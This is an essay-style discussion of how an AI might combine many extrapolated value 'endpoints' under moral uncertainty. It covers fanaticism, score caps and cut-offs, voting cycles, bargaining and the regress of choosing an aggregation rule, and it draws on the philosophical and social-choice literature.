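Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, thinks we should accept fanaticism, the view that for any probability above zero and any modest certain benefit, some finite prize is large enough to make a gamble on it better. In his main example, you can donate $2,000 to a malaria charity that will certainly save one life, or to research with a tiny chance of making infinitely many happy lives possible in the far future. Even if that chance were 1 in 10^100, the probability-weighted sum would favour the research. A large enough finite number of happy lives would give the same result.

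He admits that this is very counterintuitive but argues that our intuitions about small probabilities are poor. Studies have found that jurors are as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as on evidence with a rate of 1 in a million. Many people also consider an operation with a 1 percent risk of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk.

The alternatives have problems too. Suppose you hold a ticket for one more year of happy life, and someone offers you ten times as many years if you accept a 0.1 percent smaller chance of getting them. This trade seems good, and so does the next one on the same terms. After 50,000 trades, you have less than one chance in 10^21 of living for 10^50,000 years. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2024) prove that every theory must handle such cases in one of three unattractive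 ways. A reckless theory recommends trading all the way to the last ticket. A timid theory sometimes advises against taking a tiny extra risk, however large the gain. A non-transitive theory allows each ticket to be better than the one before without the last being better than the first.

Wilkinson adds that people who reject fanaticism may have to let their choices depend on facts they cannot affect, such as how good life was in ancient Egypt. They may also have to reject a ranking of two gambles that they already know they would accept if they learned more.

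There are arguments for and against fanaticism. Kosonen's *Expected Value Fanaticism* includes the objection that fanatics are vulnerable to money pumps, in which someone accepts a series of trades that leaves them worse off. Barrett defends a more moderate view in *In Defence of Moderation*. In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney argues that a general rejection of fanaticism conflicts with three plausible principles, including that any outcome could be better or worse. He suggests that people who dislike fanaticism should leave some of these gambles unranked. That may be reasonable for a person, but an AI would still need another rule for choosing between them. People have mostly managed without formal decision theory, and the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel replies to Beckstead and Thomas in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024) that if the theory gives bad results,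 that counts against the theory.

MacAskill and colleagues draw the more limited conclusion that tiny probabilities of enormous value aren't a special problem for moral uncertainty. The same problem already arises when we are uncertain only about facts, so the best solution in one case is likely to be the best in the other.

The arguments about gambles apply directly to extrapolation if an endpoint's weight is the probability that its values are correct. One percent isn't even a tiny probability, and most people would probably prefer a 1 percent chance of saving a million lives to saving ten for certain. Choosing D would be much the same if the scores for D and A really had a common unit, but D's victory is suspicious because nobody has shown that they do. If endpoints instead represent parties with claims, a weight of 1 percent isn't a probability, and arguments about gambles give no reason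 to let one party overrule the other 99.

The common unit is also harder to check than the facts in an ordinary gamble. Baker considers "amplified" copies of a moral theory, which favour the same actions for the same reasons but on which, say, a million times as much is at stake. Evidence about the world can give us reason to doubt a stranger's promise of vast rewards, but arguments about ethics support a theory and its amplified copy equally. An AI comparing two endpoints that differ only in this way would face the same difficulty.

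### The opposite failure

A rule that avoids fanaticism by ignoring how much is at stake creates other problems. Szabo and colleagues acknowledge that under the highest median, a theory with more than half the weight decides the outcome alone, however high the stakes are according to the other theories. Large minorities can also lose their influence. In the distant-second version of the original laboratory example, the median scores are 0 for A, 1 for B and 2 for C, so C wins. C would still win if group 1, which has 45 percent of the weight, scored A at a million.

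Baker illustrates a similar objection to normalisation with someone who has equal credence in two views: Peter Singer's view that we must give up a great deal to help people in poverty, and Dudeism, a joke religion that recommends taking it easy. Intuitively, she should spend much more of her time and money on helping others than on leisure such as bowling, but normalisation gives the two views equal influence.

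A minority endpoint may also be right. The decisive argument that some animal suffers terribly might be so hard to find that only one run in a hundred finds it. Majority rules would treat that run as an error. Before applying such a rule, the AI could present that run's argument to the other 99. If most of them changed their minds, the original count would have been a poor guide to what the person would value on reflection. If they understood the argument and rejected it, there would be more reason to set that run aside. This test takes into account the reasons for the disagreement, which vote counts and scores leave out.

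On the claims reading, a minority can deserve influence even when it persuades nobody. One percent of humanity is about 80 million people. If they always voted together against everyone else, plurality, Borda and the highest median could repeatedly give them nothing. A random ballot would give them their favourite one time in a hundred, and bargaining might let them trade influence on most questions for more influence on the one they care about most. Both methods give minorities influence without relying on their claims about how much is at stake, though the random ballot would still leave a 1 percent chance of D even if D could never be undone.

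### Caps and cut-offs

Designers could instead keep the weighted sum and cap the scores. Baker considers a formula that leaves small scores almost unchanged but never exceeds 100:

*U*(*x*) = 100 × tanh(*x* / 100)

Under this formula, D's total falls from 10,000 to 1, while A's stays at about 9.9, so A wins. But the cap also hides real differences. Suppose a theory with 49 percent credence scores option X at 100,000 and option Y at 0, while a theory with 51 percent credence scores X at 0 and Y at 10,000. X seems clearly better, but the cap reduces both large scores to 100, so Y wins by 51 to 49.

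A cap also misrepresents some endpoints, such as total utilitarianism, which holds that each extra happy life matters as much as the one before, however many there already are. Baker quotes the philosopher Bradley Monton, who says that one can always consider more "sweet little orphans", and that each matters as much as the others. A cap can still be defensible as a limit on such an endpoint's influence.

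The cap determines how small a minority can overrule everyone else. If the other endpoints all score the same favourite at 10 and D at 0, an endpoint of weight *w* that scores D at the cap *L* wins when *wL* > 10(1 − *w*), or *w* > 10 / (*L* + 10).

| Highest score allowed | Weight above which one endpoint can overrule all the others |
|---|---|
| 10 | 50% |
| 100 | 9.1% |
| 990 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 0.01% |

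Szabo and colleagues favour a moderate amount of trimming as a compromise, but with trimming, a single additional run could change the decision. With 100 runs and 10 percent trimmed at each end, ten runs that score D at 1,000,000 have no influence, while eleven determine the outcome. Reducing the weight of unreliable endpoints, as Szabo and Modgil do in their later work, has a more gradual effect but wouldn't stop D, because dividing the last run's weight by ten still leaves D with a total of about 1,000.

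The designers could also set a cut-off that ignores every endpoint with less than, say, 2 percent of the weight. This excludes the 1 percent endpoint, but it can also exclude a majority. If 99 runs end in 99 slightly different sets of values, each has only 1 percent, and the cut-off ignores them all. A guaranteed minimum has the opposite problem, because a view can gain influence by splitting into ten variants that each get at least 2 percent. Both rules therefore depend on how the designers group similar endpoints. An endpoint can't get around a cap on scores or a trimmed mean by splitting, because those rules add up the weight of all the variants.

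No theory of moral uncertainty supplies the cap or the cut-off. Baker raises a further difficulty for someone unsure whether to use a cap at all. If she compares the capped and uncapped rules by how much each treats as being at stake, the uncapped rule wins because only it allows infinite stakes. At some point she has to adopt a rule without comparing stakes in this way. Designers would face the same problem. If they chose the cap after seeing the endpoints, they could also choose which minorities to silence.

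### Excluding endpoints as insane

The most direct remedy is to remove endpoints that result from madness. The designers would need to identify these by how each run reached its values rather than by how many other runs agree with it. If most runs ended in madness, producing the "vote by the mad" that Muehlhauser and Williamson fear, the rules that protect against rare extremes would make things worse. The highest median would reflect the insane majority's judgments, and trimming or a cut-off could remove the few sane runs.

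Addiction is a fairly clear case. In a comment under their post, Yudkowsky says that a version of him addicted to heroin would think heroin was an excellent idea. He doesn't want the strength of that craving to count as a reason to give him heroin. He would judge such futures by his current values, including his views about which new desires he would want fulfilled. That test would exclude the addicted version, however highly it rated heroin, but it could also exclude a version that had learned something he can't yet recognise using his current values.

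Sobel's "better off dead" objection raises a harder case, in which an idealised advisor who has known a far richer existence sees the actual person's life as we might see our own after severe brain damage. The advisor might then conclude that the person would be better off dead. Muehlhauser and Williamson accept that death is sometimes good for a person, so this conclusion alone doesn't prove that the advisor is mad. They worry that the comparison biases the advisor, and they think a parliament of advisors may still have this problem.

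Yudkowsky suggests correcting the bias instead of removing the advisor. People tend to judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to their current situation, and losses typically hurt about twice as much as equal gains please. If the AI first converted these reactions into a consistent valuation of the outcomes, the advisor would no longer treat an ordinary life as an enormous loss. This keeps what the advisor has learned, but it works only for errors that the designers can identify. If the advisor still recommended death after the correction, the designers would have to decide whether to believe it.

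## Should endpoints decide once or case by case?

After settling which endpoints count, designers have to decide how often to consult them. The endpoints could choose one lasting goal or successor system that governs every later decision without consulting them again. Cederborg's delegates vote this way. Or the AI could apply its aggregation rule to each choice separately, as Kira's parliament does when it picks her dinner.

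### Separate votes can go round in a circle

A cycle of majorities makes it hard to pick a winner from a single list, and when the votes happen at different times, it can also make the AI's behaviour inconsistent. Newberry and Ord call this a major theoretical defect of the moral parliament. In their example, three theories with equal credence rank the options A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. In separate votes on each pair, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with two thirds of the delegates. The delegates cannot trade, because each vote settles a single question.

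Suppose the laboratory is working on A, and each endpoint scores its first, second and third choices at 10, 5 and 0. A contractor offers to convert the laboratory to C for a fee that lowers every endpoint's score by 1 point. Two of the three endpoints gain, so the AI accepts. It then accepts offers to convert from C to B and from B back to A, each for the same fee. The laboratory is working on A again, and every endpoint is 3 points worse off.

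The AI can avoid this loss by looking ahead. At C, it can foresee that accepting B will lead it back to A. Two endpoints prefer C to A, so it stays at C and pays only one fee. MacAskill and colleagues doubt that cases like this count much against a rule. Gustafsson takes them more seriously in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* (2022), but his main argument doesn't depend on a cycle or on anyone exploiting the AI.

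### A policy that every endpoint considers worse

Gustafsson earlier defended following the theory one has the most credence in. He now argues that this can lead to choices that are worse, according to every theory, than the opposite choices.

In a version of his case with endpoints, an AI gives endpoints X and Y equal weight. It is about to read a box of Fred's letters, which will raise the weight of one endpoint to 60 percent and lower the other to 40. It will then choose between a compromise and a one-sided plan that suits whichever endpoint the letters support.

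| Letters support | Weights of X and Y | One-sided plan, scores for X and Y | Compromise, scores for X and Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 60%, 40% | 5, 1 | 4, 4 |
| Y | 40%, 60% | 1, 5 | 4, 4 |

An AI that follows the heavier endpoint chooses the one-sided plan in both cases. With only two options, Borda gives the same result, and so do range and variance normalisation if the AI rescales the scores for each decision.

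Now consider these choices before the AI opens the box. Both endpoints are equally likely to be right, and the letters are equally likely to support either. Since evidence for X would make X 60 percent likely to be right, the letters must have a 60 percent chance of supporting X if X is in fact right. By X's standard, the two policies are then worth:

- always choosing the one-sided plan: 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4
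- always choosing the compromise: 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 4 = 4

The figures for Y are the same. Whichever endpoint is right, the AI would do better to compromise every time, and showing this doesn't require comparing X's points with Y's. Looking ahead doesn't help, because the AI makes only one choice, whatever the letters contain. In general, if the letters move the weights by ε, the one-sided policy is worth 3 + 4ε, which is worse than compromising as long as the heavier endpoint's weight stays below 75 percent.

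The available options depend on what the letters contain, which may seem contrived, so Gustafsson gives a second version. In it, a random event determines whether the AI can choose a plan that suits X or one that suits Y. The plan is worth 7 to the endpoint it suits and 1 to the other, while the compromise is worth 6 to each. Under the same rules, the AI chooses the plan when it suits the endpoint with more weight and compromises otherwise. With weights of 60 and 40 percent, this policy is worth 5.3 by either standard, compared with 6 for always compromising.

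### Planning ahead or fixing the scale

One reply is to have the endpoints vote on a complete plan before the letters arrive. There are four plans, because the AI can choose either option after either kind of evidence. X gives its highest score, 4.6, to the plan that takes the one-sided option if the letters support X and compromises otherwise. Y ranks the reverse of this plan first. Both rank constant compromise second and the constant one-sided policy third, so Borda selects constant compromise.

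Gustafsson objects that sticking to such a plan makes the right choice depend on options that are no longer available. It also gives special authority to the moment when the AI made the plan, and he sees no reason to favour any one moment. He adds that someone who commits in advance to their favourite theory's plan has to ignore moral evidence that arrives later.

These objections are weaker for an AI than for a person, because designers can build a system that keeps to a plan, and the plan can specify how to respond to each kind of evidence. But the plan can cover only evidence and decisions that somebody foresaw. The designers also have to choose when the AI makes the plan, and if they wait until after the letters arrive, they face the original problem again.

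Another reply is to keep choosing case by case but to fix the scale once, over all possible options. Gustafsson points out that this fails for several rules in their simplest form. If there are infinitely many options, an option's Borda score is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. A theory such as total utilitarianism has no best possible option, so its range is undefined too. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues avoid this in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* by weighting options with the decision-maker's fundamental prior, which stays fixed. If she updated it, the scale would change, and she might choose one option knowing that she would then wish she had chosen another. Gustafsson finds it implausible that what someone should do now depends on the probabilities she started with.

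But even an arbitrary scale solves the problem if it stays the same. Suppose each of X's points counts as much as *k* of Y's. When the letters support X, the one-sided plan gives X 1 more point and Y 3 fewer, so the AI chooses it only if 0.6*k* is more than 0.4 × 3, that is, if *k* is above 2. When the letters support Y, the AI chooses the one-sided plan only if *k* is below ½. No single *k* satisfies both conditions, so the AI can't follow the policy that both endpoints consider worse. Rescaling for each decision amounts to changing *k* between decisions.

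This is why Gustafsson concludes that maximising expected choiceworthiness might be the best approach even if its exchange rates are arbitrary. This agrees with Harsanyi's theorem, which also requires fixed multipliers but does not determine their values.

But the guarantee assumes that weights are credences and change only with evidence. On the claims reading, weights are shares of influence, which could change because people are born or because the designers add more runs. The following example borrows numbers that Gustafsson uses for another purpose. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two endpoints has its weight raised to 75 percent. The AI can then choose a plan worth 5 to that endpoint and 1 to the other, or a plan worth 2 to that endpoint and 6 to the other. Even if the endpoints share a common unit, the weighted sum favours the first plan by 4 to 3. Before the toss, though, each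 endpoint expects (5 + 1)/2 = 3 from a policy of choosing the first plan and (2 + 6)/2 = 4 from a policy of choosing the second. So if endpoints are claimants, designers would have to fix the weights as well as the scale.

### Small and grand worlds

Bargaining raises a related problem, because its result depends on how many decisions the parties bargain over at once. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt illustrate this with the two choices from Greaves's talk (whether to kill one person or let two die, and where to donate). In a "small-world" model, utilitarianism and common-sense morality bargain over each choice separately. With equal credences, and each theory's worst outcome as the disagreement point, the Nash solution is to toss a fair coin for each choice, which is worth 0 to each theory. In a "grand-world" model, the theories bargain over both choices together and reach the compromise that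 is worth 9 to each.

The most fundamental model covers every decision the AI will ever make, but it is impossible to use in practice. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt therefore want models that cover fewer decisions to give approximately the same answers, which they call "small-world consistency". The Nash solution violates this condition, but adding up scores on a fixed scale satisfies it when the value of each choice is independent of the others. The best option in each decision is then also part of the best overall set of choices.

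Plant gives a more everyday case. A student has 40 percent credence in a theory that favours reducing existential risk and 60 percent in one that favours reducing poverty. Bargaining over her career alone suggests splitting her working life between the two causes, which would probably make her ineffective at both. If the theories bargain over her career and donations together, she can specialise in one cause and give most of her donations to the other. Plant replies to the small-worlds problem that planning a life is complicated even for someone certain about morality. That is true, but such a person can often leave a minor decision out of her plans without much effect on the rest, whereas in bargaining the omitted decision may be what one side needed to offer.

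Including future decisions requires estimating how likely they are to arise. Suppose X and Y have equal weight, and winning today's decision is worth 4 points to X and 1 to Y. A second decision may arise later, and winning it would be worth 1 to X and 4 to Y. Losing either decision is worth 0, and if X and Y reach no deal, a random ballot settles each one. In the Nash solution, Y always wins the second decision if it arises, and X gets a better chance of winning today in return.

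| Estimated chance that the second decision arises | Chance that X wins today |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 10% | 61% |
| 20% | 71% |
| 50% | 100% |

Today's choice therefore depends heavily on a forecast about a different decision. The calculation also gets harder as the list of decisions grows, since thirty yes-or-no decisions can combine in more than a billion ways. An AI can avoid comparing all the combinations if the decisions are independent, but large decisions, such as what kind of successor to build, affect the value of most others.

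### What each design costs an AI

A single lasting choice removes the inconsistency between votes and gives the endpoints the most room to trade. How well it suits later circumstances depends on what the endpoints choose. If the laboratory commits to a particular vaccine programme and another laboratory completes the same vaccine in the third year, the remaining seven years are largely wasted. If it commits to the goal of preventing epidemics, the AI can move on to another disease. Committing to a goal therefore lets the AI adapt to new facts, but not correct a mistake in the values behind the goal. If the designers later discover that the AI misread the record of Fred's life in every run, a successor that no longer consults the endpoints has no reason to change its goal.

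Consulting the endpoints repeatedly allows such corrections, but it also reopens old deals. In the example above, Y gives up influence today in exchange for winning the second decision. If the AI restarts the bargaining when that decision arises, X has already received its share and has no reason to concede. If Y foresees this, it won't make the deal. Plant suggests that a stronger theory would often "play nice", because it will need the weaker one's cooperation later. This resembles the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players who expect to meet again can each do best by cooperating. The incentive to cooperate disappears when one of the options would end the consultations, for instance by building a successor that represents only the current majority.

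Endpoints that expect further votes may also resist learning. Plant notes that each sub-agent is certain of its own theory, so it will oppose study that seems likely to reduce its share of the resources. This may matter less if credences are well calibrated. In the example of Fred's letters, each endpoint expects the evidence to support it, so both should be willing to open the box. The problem is more serious when endpoints can predict how their weights will change. If the designers plan more runs starting from Fred at twenty, an endpoint that mostly comes from Fred at fifty can expect to lose weight and has reason to vote against those runs.

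Newberry and Ord recommend a middle course, in which the parliament meets for decisions with significant moral stakes and reasonably clear options. They also link the inconsistency between votes to the parliament's resistance to fanaticism. Because a theory's seats depend only on its credence, separate votes can't reflect that one decision has higher stakes under that theory than another. A fixed scale would reflect this, but it could let a rare endpoint with enormous scores dominate the outcome.

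Newberry and Ord leave open when a parliament should be able to repeal its earlier decisions. In the original laboratory example, groups 2 and 3 together have 55 of the 100 seats. If a simple majority can repeal a deal, they can cancel what they promised group 1 as soon as it has done its part. If repeal takes 60 seats, group 1 can protect the deal, but it can also stop the parliament from correcting any mistake that favours it.

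## Does choosing a rule bring the arbitrariness back?

The number of votes needed to repeal a deal is one more setting that designers would have to choose for themselves. There are so many of these settings that one might object to combining endpoints at all:

1. Following one endpoint and ignoring the rest would be arbitrary, so designers should combine them.
2. Different aggregation rules choose different options from the same endpoints.
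3. Nothing shows which rule is right.
4. So choosing a rule is arbitrary too.

The laboratory supports step 2. For the rules that use scores, the table assumes a common scale.

| Rule | Close-second version | Distant-second version |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | A | A |
| Pairwise majority | B | B |
| Borda | B | B |
| Weighted sum | B | A |
| Variance normalisation | B | A |
| Highest median | B | C |
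| Maximin | B | B |

In the distant-second version, designers could get whichever programme they wanted by choosing the right rule, without changing a single run, weight or score.

### Eight methods for one health budget

In *Moral Parliament Tool for Allocating Healthcare Resources*, Clatterbuck, Fischer and colleagues found similar disagreement when they divided a health budget. They used software from the research organisation Rethink Priorities that lets a user change the method of combining a set of moral views while keeping the views fixed.

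The software represents each moral view, or "worldview", by the weights it gives to different kinds of benefit, such as benefits to children or to future people. It describes each project by how its benefits divide between the same categories. For example, 10 percent of the benefits of research into a new Covid vaccine go to people now alive and 90 percent to future people. A worldview called Rule of Rescue, which favours people in immediate danger, gives present people a weight of 1 and future people a weight of 0, so it counts only 10 percent of the benefits on this dimension. Social Engineer, which prioritises transforming healthcare for future societies, uses weights of 0.25 and 1, so it counts 0.25 × 10 + 1 × 90 = 92.5 percent. Antiviral drugs help only people now alive, so Rule of Rescue counts 100 percent of their benefits and Social Engineer counts 25 percent.

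The other four worldviews were utilitarianism, libertarianism, one that stresses people's capabilities, and one that tries to make up for past inequalities. Each of the six had an equal share of the parliament, which had to divide a Covid budget between air filters in schools, mask mandates, antivirals, vaccine research and a campaign to get more people to take existing vaccines.

| Method | How it decides | Result |
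|---|---|---|
| Expected choiceworthiness | Highest weighted sum of scores | Everything to vaccine research |
| Maximin | Highest score for the least satisfied worldview | A very even split between projects |
| Approval voting | Most worldviews consider the allocation good enough | Only vaccine research and the vaccine campaign |
| Borda | Most points | Everything to the vaccine campaign |
| Moral Marketplace | Each worldview spends a sixth of the budget | Several projects, but nothing for mask mandates |
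| My Favorite Theory | The largest worldview decides | No result, because all are the same size |

The other two methods are Nash bargaining and ranked-choice voting. Nash bargaining starts from the Moral Marketplace result and also spreads the money widely. *A Moral Parliament Tool for Navigating Bioethical Disagreements* (Clatterbuck, 2025) reports that ranked-choice voting also selects the vaccine campaign.

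The results also depend on the settings. These figures assume that each extra dollar does as much good as the last. When Clatterbuck assumed diminishing returns instead, expected choiceworthiness gave only a slight majority of the budget to the two vaccine projects, and maximin gave more to antivirals. Approval voting also needs a threshold. According to Rethink Priorities' *Metanormative Methods*, a guide to the original tool, a delegate by default approves any allocation worth at least 80 percent of the best it could get, but users can change the threshold.

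Some of the disagreement comes from how the software works. To save computing time, its Borda method compares only single projects, so it could not have chosen a split even if every worldview preferred one. The worldviews and projects are also invented, and every project has the same total benefit. The exercise therefore shows that the choice of method can matter a great deal, but not how often it would matter for real endpoints. Rethink Priorities concludes from experience with the tool that uncertainty about how to combine moral views does not appear less severe than uncertainty about morality itself.

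### Decisions that come before the vote

Baum (2020) argues in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* that the designers of an AI that follows society's values must make three ethical decisions: whose values count, how to measure them and how to combine them.

Deciding whose values count can settle a dispute in advance. Suppose most people would want humanity to stay technologically unenhanced. An AI that counts only humans' values might then prevent enhanced successors from existing. If it counted the successors' values too, it would have to weigh their wish to exist against the human wish to stay human. Children raise a more familiar problem, since people under 15 make up about a quarter of humanity and usually can't vote.

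The way we measure people's values matters because those values are not consistent. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how people value future gains and losses, which found discount rates from −6 percent to infinity. At −6 percent the future matters more than the present, and at infinity it doesn't matter at all. Much of this variation seems to come from how the studies measured the rates. Similarly, if an environmentalist drives fast but thinks she should drive more slowly, a self-driving car's speed could depend on whether it learned from her driving or asked her how she should drive.

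Extrapolation is itself a way of measuring values, and it may not improve them. Baum gives the example of the philosopher David Benatar, who concluded after careful reflection that it is wrong to have children. Baum thinks Benatar's earlier, common-sense view was probably better. Designers also have to decide whether people should reflect alone or together. Yudkowsky hoped that growing up together would make people nicer, but groups can pressure their members to conform.

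Combining values can't be neutral either. One person may believe that nobody should pollute excessively, and another that nobody should restrict how people drive. If both treat their principle as absolute, the AI has to override one of them. Counting everyone equally might have helped keep Microsoft's chatbot Tay from learning to be vugar from a small group of very active users, but it can also let a majority oppress a minority.

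Designers can't leave these decisions to the AI, because the AI would need a method for making them. Baum compares this to women's suffrage in the United States and elsewhere, where only men voted on whether women could vote. He concludes that social choice can at most reduce how much designers impose their own views, and that these three decisions may matter more than whether designers use social choice or a fixed moral theory.

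That is a strong argument against designers who hope to avoid ethics altogether, but a weaker one against those who only want to impose less of their own ethics. Someone who chooses Borda influences the result, but the result can still change if the endpoints change. An AI with a fixed moral theory would ignore that change.

### Letting the endpoints choose the rule

One response to step 3 is to let the endpoints vote on the rule. Suppose the candidate rules in the distant-second version are plurality, Borda and the highest median, which would choose programmes A, B and C respectively. If each group judges a rule by the programme it would choose, group 1 ranks plurality first, group 2 the highest median and group 3 Borda. The vote on rules then has the same structure as the vote on programmes, so each rule selects itself. A vote on how to vote on rules would give the same three results, and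 so would every further vote.

Perhaps designers could at least exclude rules that don't select themselves. If the only candidates are plurality and Borda, groups 2 and 3 both favour Borda, because they prefer B to A. Plurality then selects Borda by 55 votes to 45. But plurality selected itself when the highest median was also a candidate, so whether a rule passes this test can depend on which other rules are candidates.

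A stricter version of the test requires a rule to select itself for every set of rankings and every list of rivals. In 2000 the economist Semih Koray proved that, among rules that treat all options alike and choose an option if every voter ranks it first, only dictatorships pass. Part of the difficulty is that majority preferences can form a cycle, in which case, whatever option a rule picks, a majority would prefer a rule that picked a different one.

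The economists Salvador Barberà and Matthew Jackson studied a weaker property in 2004. They call a voting rule self-stable if the voters, using that rule, would not replace it with another. More than one rule can be self-stable. Suppose 60 of 100 endpoints usually favour change and want 51 votes to be enough for it, while the other 40 want to require 67. If the rule starts at 51, a proposal to raise it to 67 gets only 40 votes and fails. If it starts at 67, a proposal to lower it to 51 gets 60 votes and also fails. Both rules are self-stable, so the endpoints keep whichever one the designers started with.

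### When the regress settles down

The economist Philip Trammell showed in 2019 that this kind of regress can sometimes end in a definite answer. Someone unsure which rule is right can combine the scores that the rules give an option, then combine those results, and so on. Under certain conditions, the scores converge.

Suppose two endpoints have equal weight and a common scale. A one-sided plan is worth 10 to one endpoint and 0 to the other, while a compromise is worth 3.5 to each. The AI is unsure which of two rules to use. One averages the two scores. The other is more cautious and gives the lower score three quarters of the weight. At each new level, the AI applies both rules to the two results from the level before.

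| Level | One-sided plan, average | One-sided plan, cautious rule | Compromise, either rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 2.50 | 3.50 |
| 2 | 3.75 | 3.13 | 3.50 |
| 3 | 3.44 | 3.28 | 3.50 |
| 4 | 3.36 | 3.32 | 3.50 |
| Limit | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.50 |

The rules give different results at the first two levels, but both favour the compromise from the third level on. The gap between the one-sided plan's two scores shrinks to a quarter of its previous size at each level.

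The process fails if one rule always takes the lowest score and the other always takes the highest, because the one-sided plan then gets 0 and 10 at every level. It also can't start if the rules produce only rankings, because there are no scores to converge.

Even when the scores converge, the answer depends on which rules the AI considers. If the cautious rule gave the lower score 60 percent of the weight instead of 75, the one-sided plan's score would converge to 4.44, and that plan would beat the compromise. Trammell's approach is still useful for someone who already has definite credences in a few comparable rules. But designers would have to choose those rules and credences, or explain where they come from.

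Some philosophers conclude from the regress that at least one norm must apply to everyone, whatever they believe. Such a norm would end the regress in principle, but designers would still need to identify it.

### Where do axioms get their authority?

Designers could instead look for a rule that satisfies plausible conditions, or axioms. This is better than choosing a rule by its result in one case, because axioms apply to every case, so designers have to be consistent. But Arrow's theorem shows that plausible axioms can conflict, so designers also need a reason to keep some and drop others.

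Even a simple principle can support two rules. Acting on what one believes most strongly could mean following the theory with the highest credence or choosing the option most likely to be best, and these can conflict.

Rethink Priorities suggests judging methods by whether their results seem right and whether they fit the kind of agent making the decision. The first test is awkward for value extrapolation because designers would judge the results by their own present intuitions, which extrapolation was meant to improve on. The second test gives more independent guidance. Bargaining between parties that each control part of a budget fits a charity with separate departments, but it is an odd description of one person's thinking. Likewise, designers have a reason to correct for shared errors if endpoints are evidence, and to protect minorities if endpoints are claims. Such reasons can rule out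 some methods, but they don't settle how much protection a minority should get.

Clatterbuck and colleagues propose asking participants which methods they consider fairest, and having them rank the recommendations without knowing which method produced each one. Hiding the methods would keep participants from supporting one just because they like its name. But someone would still have to combine their answers, and people may prefer whichever recommendation suits them.

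### Giving the actual person the final say

For a single person, a simpler solution may be to let the actual, unidealised person choose among her ideal selves, as Horne (2022) argues in *Too many cooks*. His example is Greenie, who cares strongly about the environment, her health, her relationships and much else. Her ideal selves include a conservationist, a climate scientist, a green-technology banker and an eco-terrorist. They all know the facts and reason perfectly, but they want very different lives for her.

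Horne rejects the suggestion that Greenie should follow the ideal self most like her present self. There are many ways to measure similarity, and her present values may rest on mistakes, so being close to them gives an ideal self no special authority. He also considers a vote among the ideal selves. He expects some voting rule could overcome the technical problems, but objects that ordinary people couldn't work out the result and might not feel moved to act on it.

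Instead, Horne says that Greenie should do what one particular ideal self would want, the one she would choose if she knew about them all. That self acts like a trustee who looks after her interests without having to follow her current wishes. One might ask why an ill-informed person should have the final say. Horne replies that idealisation has already removed the options that depend on ignorance or poor reasoning, so she is choosing only between equally ideal selves.

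The proposal gives a person some control over who she becomes, but it has three problems when an AI does the extrapolating. Her choice might depend on how the AI describes the candidates or which one it describes first, and Horne accepts that his solution works only if she would make a definite choice. The time of the choice could matter, because Fred at twenty and Fred at fifty might pick different selves. And humanity has no single actual self to choose for everyone, so designers would again have to combine many people's choices. Horne's objections to voting are also weaker here, since an AI could calculate the result and act on it even if the person could do neither.

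The philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that there is always a fact about which ideal self has authority. A person's present attitudes might not settle it, because she may be torn between ways of reflecting or wrong to trust the one she prefers. Asking what her idealised self would approve of is circular, and the test is too easy to pass, because someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips could approve of the brainwashing.

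Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with patterns of light. The present Carlsmith can't understand these patterns and would rather have a world of happy puppies. He thinks he would partly have to decide, rather than discover, whether to defer to the larger mind. Idealised selves can advise him, but he has to choose how far to trust them. He says he hasn't fully worked out this view.

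This seems right for decisions about one's own life. But when designers choose which idealisation has authority, they choose for everyone else too. They could instead have the AI show each person what different ideal selves would advise and let her decide. That would work for personal choices, but people who must share one outcome would still need a rule for combining their decisions.

### Less arbitrary, but not free of it

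None of these approaches removes the designers' choice completely. But choosing a rule is often less arbitrary than choosing an endpoint, contrary to step 4 of the original argument. In the close-second version, drawing an endpoint at random in proportion to its weight leads to B only 20 percent of the time, while drawing one of the seven rules in the first table at random leads to B six times out of seven. The second figure depends on which rules are in the table, but the comparison shows that designers may have much less influence when they choose a rule than when they choose an endpoint.

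The rules also agree about what to avoid. None of the seven would choose an option if every group scored the same alternative higher. Carlsmith similarly notes that idealised selves could be unsure which voting procedure to use and still all reject one that would be terrible for everyone. In the Covid example, Clatterbuck and colleagues found that nearly all their methods favoured vaccine research once they added more utilitarians and Social Engineers.

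When rules disagree, the AI can look for a better option before anyone picks a rule. In the distant-second version, groups 1 and 2 score B at only 1. Suppose the AI finds a way to speed up the vaccines, and both groups now score B at 4. The weighted sum, variance normalisation and the highest median then switch to B, leaving plurality as the only one of the seven rules that favours A. The choice between rules now matters less, although the designers still haven't shown that any rule is correct.

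Designers can also fix the rule before the runs begin, so that they have to guess which rule will favour the programme they want. This protection is incomplete, because designers who expect their own view to be the largest minority could still choose plurality. They would also have to fix the starting times, the order of arguments, the list of options, the scale and the disagreement point in advance, since choosing any of these later could change the result.

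If designers fix everything in advance, a rule that seemed reasonable might handle an unexpected set of endpoints badly. For example, a cut-off meant to exclude rare extremes might exclude most of the endpoints. The designers could allow the rule to be changed in such cases, but they would need to define those cases beforehand and give someone else the power to make the change. Otherwise, they could use that power to get the result they wanted.
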